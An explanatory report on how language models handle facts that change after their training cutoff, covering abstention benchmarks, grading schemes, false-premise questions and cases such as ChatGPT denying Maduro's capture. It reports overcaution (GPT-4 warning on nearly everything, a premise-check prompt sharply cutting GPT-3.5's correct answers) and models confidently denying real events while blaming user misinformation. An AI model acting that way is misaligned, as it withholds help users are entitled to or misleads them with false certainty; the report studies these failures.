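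Accuracy on the 44 answerable questions was 64% for Claude, 70% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Gemini. The models that abstained more often had lower accuracy. But if these figures count abstentions as wrong, Claude was right on 28 of the 32 questions it answered, or 88%, compared with 82% for each of the other two. The scoring alone could therefore explain the apparent conflict between accuracy and abstention in this case.

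#### New facts

The newest models often abstain when asked about facts from after their training. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January and September 2026. When "I don't know" was an option, GPT-6 Astra chose it 96.4% of the time and models in the GPT-5.6 family chose it 64 to 87% of the time. Their accuracy over all the questions fell, but they were right more often on the questions they answered.

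As with FinDendro's questions about figures from after the cutoff, the models had no old answer to doubt.

How often current models abstain can still depend more on the model than on whether it has reason to, as with GPT-4 in 2023. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct option. When it was included, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained most often. Removing the correct option raised the rate by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

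### How training changes refusal

*LLMLagBench* asked models about news events and instructed them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. For events after the last drop in each model's accuracy, the refusal rate was 99% for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4, 46% for Gemma 3 27B and 13% for the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of questions about events before February 2023, when its accuracy first fell. Grok-4 refused only 6.5% of questions about events before its own accuracy fell and 77% of questions about later events. A refusal from Grok-4 was therefore better evidence that an event was too recent for the model to know about, even though Claude refused more of the recent questions.

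In LLMLagBench, Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 questions about events in 2025 and got all 15 wrong. PLLuM, which other developers built by training Mistral Small further, got full marks on 20 of 252 questions from after the cutoff, partial marks on about 27 and zero on about 205. LLMLagBench attributes PLLuM's full marks to lucky guesses or grading errors.

LLMLagBench attributes Mistral's refusals to stronger instruction tuning. The comparison doesn't isolate tuning, since PLLuM's developers also trained it on more text. But neither model appears to have had information about the events, so they differed mainly in how they responded without it.

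Developers can train models to refuse time-sensitive questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training data of factual questions and answers. A review step finds questions that depend on a particular source or time and replaces their answers with "I don't know". A model trained this way may learn to refuse questions that sound time-sensitive without estimating how likely the answer is to have changed.

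Training can also make small models abstain as often as large ones. Wizwand's *Abstention in Question Answering on FreshQA Stale* lists models with 8 billion parameters that, after various kinds of training, abstained on 67 to 84% of questions whose answers had changed.

### Questions that don't look time-sensitive

Many FreshQA questions contain an obvious cue, such as "most recent". Models may be much less likely to add a warning when a question has no such cue.

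In an example from *LLMLagBench*, researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023. The model based its advice on higher US limits and didn't mention that its information might be out of date.

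This is a single example, and it is partly about place rather than time, since an EU limit doesn't replace a US one. But it shows how an old rule can shape advice when the user hasn't asked what the current rule is. A model trained to give a warning when asked questions like "Who is the current prime minister?" might not give one here.

*BlindToChange* (2026) deliberately includes questions that depend on a changed fact without asking about it directly. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026, and one question asks for veteran British computer scientists to invite to write a foreword. The researchers kept a question of this kind only if the model, with web search turned off, recommended the person every time. The questions therefore show that a model can make this error consistently, but not how common the error is.

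Sometimes a model gives the old answer even though it has learned the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which changed the correct answers to questions about old addresses. For one group of places, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89 to 100% of the time when the prompt had no date. *ViAdminShift* warns against treating this as missing knowledge, because most models that knew about the reform would give the new answer if the question mentioned the reform.

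The four exceptions were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer. They gave the old answer without the new one 6 to 70% of the time, and 0 to 38% of the time when the system prompt gave a date after the reform. A cutoff warning wouldn't help much with this kind of error, because the change is already in the training data.

### Whether grading encourages plain answers

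Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know", like FreshQA's, rewards guessing. LLMLagBench's scoring also rewards it: PLLuM received 20 full marks for guesses, while Mistral received none for its refusals.

Subtracting points for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unsure. Pan and colleagues start from a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so abstaining is better when p is below one half. Under this scoring, Mistral would get −15 for its attempts, and PLLuM would get about −185 if all its zeros were wrong answers.

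This reward doesn't quite suit answers that change over time. If prime ministers last two years on average, a model that was 95% sure in May 2026 that Starmer was prime minister should be less than 50% sure after about 15 months. To maximise its reward, it would name him until about September 2027 and then refuse to answer. Naming him with a caveat would be more useful throughout, but the reward has only three outcomes and gives no extra credit for a caveat.

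Another problem is that developers may calculate rewards soon after the cutoff, when nearly all the answers the model learned are still true, so training rewards it for giving them without a caveat. To teach a model to allow for change, developers would need to use questions whose answers changed after its cutoff, or simulate later dates.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding correct answers makes models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 abstained less often after the last stage of its training, which rewarded answers that a program could check. That stage covered mathematics and following instructions, so the result doesn't show how such rewards affect answers that change over time.

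Some tests now penalise guessing. AA-Omniscience, described in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, has 6,000 questions and a scale from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. K2-Horizon's developers used this test's instructions on when to abstain to produce training data, so a change in grading can directly affect how models respond.

### The value of a cutoff warning

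Unnecessary warnings waste readers' time, and missing ones can leave them with outdated answers. Suppose a reader checks the news after every abstention and trusts every plain answer. In the sample of 100 FreshQA questions, this reader would make 12 needless checks and miss 15 changes with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Gemini 3, the reader would make no needless checks but miss 45 changes. If the labels are right, Claude's replies are better for this reader unless a needless check is more than two and a half times as bad as a missed change. Checking who is prime minister takes seconds, while relying on an old lead limit could harm someone.

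But real readers may not check every time. If a model warns about nearly everything, as GPT-4 did in 2023, people have good reason to start ignoring its warnings, and a warning that people ignore doesn't reduce the damage from an outdated answer.

Zhang and Choi argue that a warning should include how often the answer is likely to change, and they give two ChatGPT replies from May 2023 that leave this out. One named Joe Biden as US president, and the other named the Milwaukee Bucks as the last basketball champions it had information on. Both gave September 2021 as ChatGPT's last update and recommended checking a reliable source.

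The answer about the Bucks was much more likely to be outdated than the answer about Biden, but ChatGPT's warnings did not reflect this difference. Biden had begun a four-year term in January 2021, so he was very likely still president. The basketball league crowns a champion every year, so the Bucks' 2021 title was almost certainly no longer the latest. A better reply would have named the Bucks as the 2021 champions and added that there had probably been a new champion since.

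A warning like this also works when the model doesn't have today's date. The warning can give the date the model's training data ends and how long such answers usually last, and the reader can use today's date to judge how likely the answer is to be outdated. For example, a model asked to name the British prime minister could answer, "Keir Starmer as of May 2026; recent prime ministers have lasted about two years." A reader in December 2026 could see that the name needs checking, and a reader in 2029 could see that it is probably wrong.

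The main drawback is that the model may get these figures wrong, since models often misreport their own cutoff and it is hard to predict how long a fact will stay true. A precise figure could also make a bad estimate look reliable. Rough wording such as "this usually changes every year or two" would avoid some of that risk and still show that a country's prime minister changes more often than its capital. The studies here count warnings but don't test whether readers act on them, so it is unclear whether people would heed this kind of warning more than the standard one.

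## Questions with false premises and true events that models deny

Someone who asks "When did Andy Burnham become prime minister?" assumes he did. A model with a May 2026 cutoff has no record of Burnham taking office, so it has to determine whether the user is mistaken or the event is too recent for its training data.

The table shows three kinds of premise that such a model could meet in December 2026.

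| Premise | At the cutoff | At the query date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False all along | False | False | "When did the UK adopt the euro?" |
| Lapsed | True | False | "How long has Keir Starmer been prime minister?" |
| Newly true | False | True | "When did Andy Burnham become prime minister?" |

If a question contains a lapsed premise, one that used to be true, the model is likely to accept it because it matches the training data. The model has more trouble using memory to distinguish a premise that was always false from one that has recently become true, because it has no record of the event in either case. It can only consider how likely the event was and how much time it has had to happen. Britain changes prime minister about every two years, so a premise that it has a new one is plausible two years after training, but a switch to the euro within six months is close to impossible.

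The same question can move between these kinds. One FreshQA question is how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse. If he married again, the premise would be newly true for a model trained before the wedding. If he then divorced, the premise would have lapsed for a model trained during the marriage. The wording would stay the same, so a model can't tell from the wording alone whether to reject the premise.

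### False premises in FreshQA

Vu and colleagues tested models without web search in April 2023 and gave credit on false-premise questions only if the model pointed out the false premise. Google's T5 and PaLM did so at most 1.6% of the time without special prompting, and larger versions were no better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did much better, probably because OpenAI had trained them to handle such questions.

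All three OpenAI models had training cutoffs in 2021. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with a total of 124 false-premise questions.

| Model | All questions, strict | All questions, relaxed | Knowledge before 2022, relaxed | Knowledge since 2022, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.8% | 32.3% | 40 of 93 | 0 of 31 |
| ChatGPT | 42.7% | 55.6% | 62 of 93 | 7 of 31 |
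| GPT-4 | 33.9% | 66.9% | 78 of 93 | 5 of 31 |

GPT-4 rejected 83.9% of the false premises about knowledge from before 2022, but only about 16% of those about later knowledge. The second figure looks worse than it is, because a model with a 2021 cutoff often couldn't know whether a premise about 2022 was false, and FreshQA gives no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. The scores therefore don't separate cases where GPT-4 accepted a false premise from cases where it declined to answer.

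In one example, the model was asked how much Elon Musk had paid for the games company Activision Blizzard, which he never bought. It replied that he had not bought the company as of September 2021 and that it had no information about later events. An automatic grader applying the strict rules marked this wrong because mentioning the cutoff could confuse the reader. A flat denial would have passed, although the model could not have known that Musk didn't buy the company in 2022.

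A model can also reject a false premise by denying a true event. Asked when Lionel Messi won his second World Cup, one model replied that the premise was invalid because he had never won a World Cup. He had won his first in December 2022. Vu and colleagues gave the answer no credit, although the model was right to reject the premise.

### Asking the model to check the premise

Vu and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt asking the model to check whether the question's premise was valid. The prompt included Google search results, so this wasn't a test of memory, but it did measure both what a model gains by rejecting more false premises and what it loses on valid questions. The table uses strict grading, and its counts are again calculated from the percentages.

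| Model | False premises rejected, without check | False premises rejected, with check | Valid questions right, without check | Valid questions right, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45 of 124 | 74 of 124 | 235 of 376 | 102 of 376 |
| GPT-4 | 88 of 124 | 96 of 124 | 290 of 376 | 279 of 376 |

GPT-3.5 gained 29 correct rejections and lost 133 correct answers. Its accuracy on never-changing questions fell from 80% to 39%, so the check's harm was not limited to questions about recent news. The results don't separate wrongful rejections from other errors, so some of the new errors may have been of another kind.

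GPT-4 handled the instruction far better: it rejected eight more false premises but answered 11 fewer of the other questions correctly. But a quarter of FreshQA's questions have a false premise, which is probably more than in ordinary use. If only one question in 20 had one, the same rates would lower GPT-4's overall accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

### Later tests

In HalluLens (2025), Bang and colleagues tested models with invented names, such as the Hong Kong bookstore mentioned earlier. The share of these names that models treated as real ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.4% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o at 42.3%. The test can't show how a model treats real news, since every premise in it is false.

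HalluLens does contain some evidence of a trade-off. In a separate task, the same 13 models answered questions based on Wikipedia, which was presumably in their training data. Llama 3.1 405B, the best at rejecting invented names, declined to answer 57% of these questions. Mistral Nemo declined only 1% but accepted 83% of the invented names. The two rates had a correlation of about −0.7 across the models. The trade-off isn't strict, since Qwen 2.5 14B had fairly low rates of both errors, at 30% and 16%. The refusals were also admissions of ignorance, which are less harmful than telling a user that something real does not exist.

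Some newer models still accept most false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, some of them about things that don't exist, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. It wrongly declined to answer less than 1% of 150 answerable questions. A developer might reasonably want to train this model to reject more premises, but that could also make it reject true premises about recent news. A test on 150 answerable questions would detect this only if some of them were about events after the model's cutoff.

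AbstentionBench has separate groups for false premises and outdated information, but its scoring can fail to distinguish doubt from denial. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out that part of the question can't be answered. "That never happened" could therefore earn the same credit as "I don't know whether that has happened", even if the event was real.

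### How rejecting false premises can lead to denying news

If a developer trains a model on questions with false premises soon after the training cutoff, almost every notable event that the questions mention but the training data lacks will be made up. The model can therefore learn to treat any event it has no record of as false. This rule works well on the day of release but becomes less accurate every month, as more real events happen that the model has no record of.

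A model that denies every event it has no record of could become much less accurate within two years of its training cutoff. If users ask it 100 questions about such events shortly after the cutoff, perhaps five of the events are real, and the model is right 95 times. Two years later, 80 might be real, and the same model would be right 20 times.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments above don't establish it. Vu and colleagues changed a prompt rather than a model's training, and HalluLens compares models that differ in many ways. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with false-premise examples and one without, and ask both about real events that happened after the cutoff.

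A model may also reject a claim because it resembles older false ones. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a model on 800 false claims about eight events that it appeared to know nothing specific about. The model had to judge each claim and give the basis for its verdict. For four of the events, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, it reported no reliable basis for its verdicts on 55 to 63% of the claims.

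For the 2024 World Economic Forum, the figure was only 17%. Conspiracy stories about the forum are older than the model's cutoff, and general knowledge is enough to refute, for example, the claim that it implants microchips in people. All 800 claims were false, so this kind of reasoning would have led the model to correct answers, but it would mislead the model if a real event sounded like a familiar rumour.

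### What a question reveals about an event

*LLMLagBench* includes the question "On what date did George Foreman die?" The boxer died on 21 March 2025. *LLMLagBench* gives the hypothetical reply "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" as an example of an answer that an automatic grader might wrongly score highly because it is reasonable given what the model learned.

The reply is less reasonable than it seems. Training data that end in 2024 might show that Foreman was alive then, but they give the model no grounds for saying he was alive in 2025. The reply also fails to account for the question, which is evidence that he has died, because people ask for the date of someone's death much more often after the person has died than before.

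Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect:

odds after the question = odds before the question × how many times likelier the question is if the event happened

Foreman was 76 when he died. Suppose a man of that age has a 4% chance of dying within a year, and the model's training data ended a year before the question. The odds that he has died are then 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042. If people are 100 times more likely to ask the question when he has died, the odds rise to 4.2, a probability of 81%.

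The table compares this with two other events. All the figures are illustrative.

| Event within a year of the cutoff | Probability before the question | If the question is 10 times likelier | If the question is 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Foreman has died | 4% | 29% | 81% |
| The US has captured Venezuela's president | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| The UK has adopted the euro | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

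A model can therefore flatly reject the question about the euro and still be right 99% of the time, but it has no basis for doing the same with the question about Foreman. Whether he is alive or dead, it could accurately reply that it has no record of his death up to its cutoff but that he may have died since.

The middle row is the most difficult. A sensational claim starts with a low probability, and a question about it adds less evidence than a question about an ordinary death, because rumours make people ask about things that never happened. Trick questions also weaken the evidence. If a tester asks for the date of death of living and dead boxers equally often, a question about Foreman's is no evidence that he has died, and the probability stays at 4%. Training on many trick questions could teach a model to treat ordinary users as testers.

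The result also depends on how much time the model thinks has passed. One day after the cutoff, the chance that Foreman has died is about 0.01%, and a question that is 100 times more likely to be asked if he has died raises it to only about 1%. After five years with the same yearly risk, the question would raise the chance to about 96%. Many models assume that the present is their cutoff date, and they would have good reason to reject the question if that were correct.

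### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the search service Perplexity why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free default versions of the first three, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes the WIRED article. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got the news right.

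ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that the US had not invaded Venezuela and Maduro had not been captured. It attributed the user's supposed confusion to causes such as sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity rejected the question's premise just as firmly and suggested that any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

Both services could search the web, but apparently neither used an up-to-date search for this question. WIRED used a version of ChatGPT with a training cutoff of September 2024, and described the wrong answers as expected behaviour for models with a cutoff. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI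 is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference must be whether ChatGPT searched. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use fewer resources on the answer.

A search would have prevented the error, as CJR says, but the failure to search doesn't explain why ChatGPT was so certain. About 15 months had passed since the model's cutoff, so it could not rule out the event from memory. By the illustrative figures above, it should have put the probability of Maduro's capture between 9 and 50%, and so should have searched or said it didn't know.

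Perplexity wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and CJR calls the answer technically accurate because it included that date. This seems too generous, since the date applied only to the claim about the presidency. The denial of the invasion had no date and was false.

### Former office holders in broadcasters' tests

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, reports milder errors of a similar kind. Journalists in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, but this figure includes both invented details and outdated information, so it doesn't show how common outdated answers were.

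Several of the outdated answers named people who had left office or died:

- **The pope:** When asked "Who is the Pope?", ChatGPT answered "Francis" in a test by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and Copilot and Gemini did the same in tests by the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO, RNZ (2025) reports. Francis had died, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The errors date from May 2025, the month after Francis's death, according to heise's *European Broadcasting Union*.
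- **The German chancellor:** An assistant named Olaf Scholz a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over, in a test by the German broadcaster DW.
- **The head of NATO:** In the same set of tests, an assistant named Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

The assistants may have taken the old names from their training data or, if they searched the web, from outdated pages. The reported answer "Francis" has no caveat, though press reports may have shortened the replies. If the answer came from training data, there was reason to add a caveat because of the pope's age (he was 88 when he died).

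Questions such as who is pope give no sign that anything has changed, and a user who is told it is Francis gets old information. The question about Maduro correctly described an event that the models lacked information about, but ChatGPT and Perplexity treated it as the user's mistake. CJR warns that confident denials like these could persuade users that someone had manipulated them.
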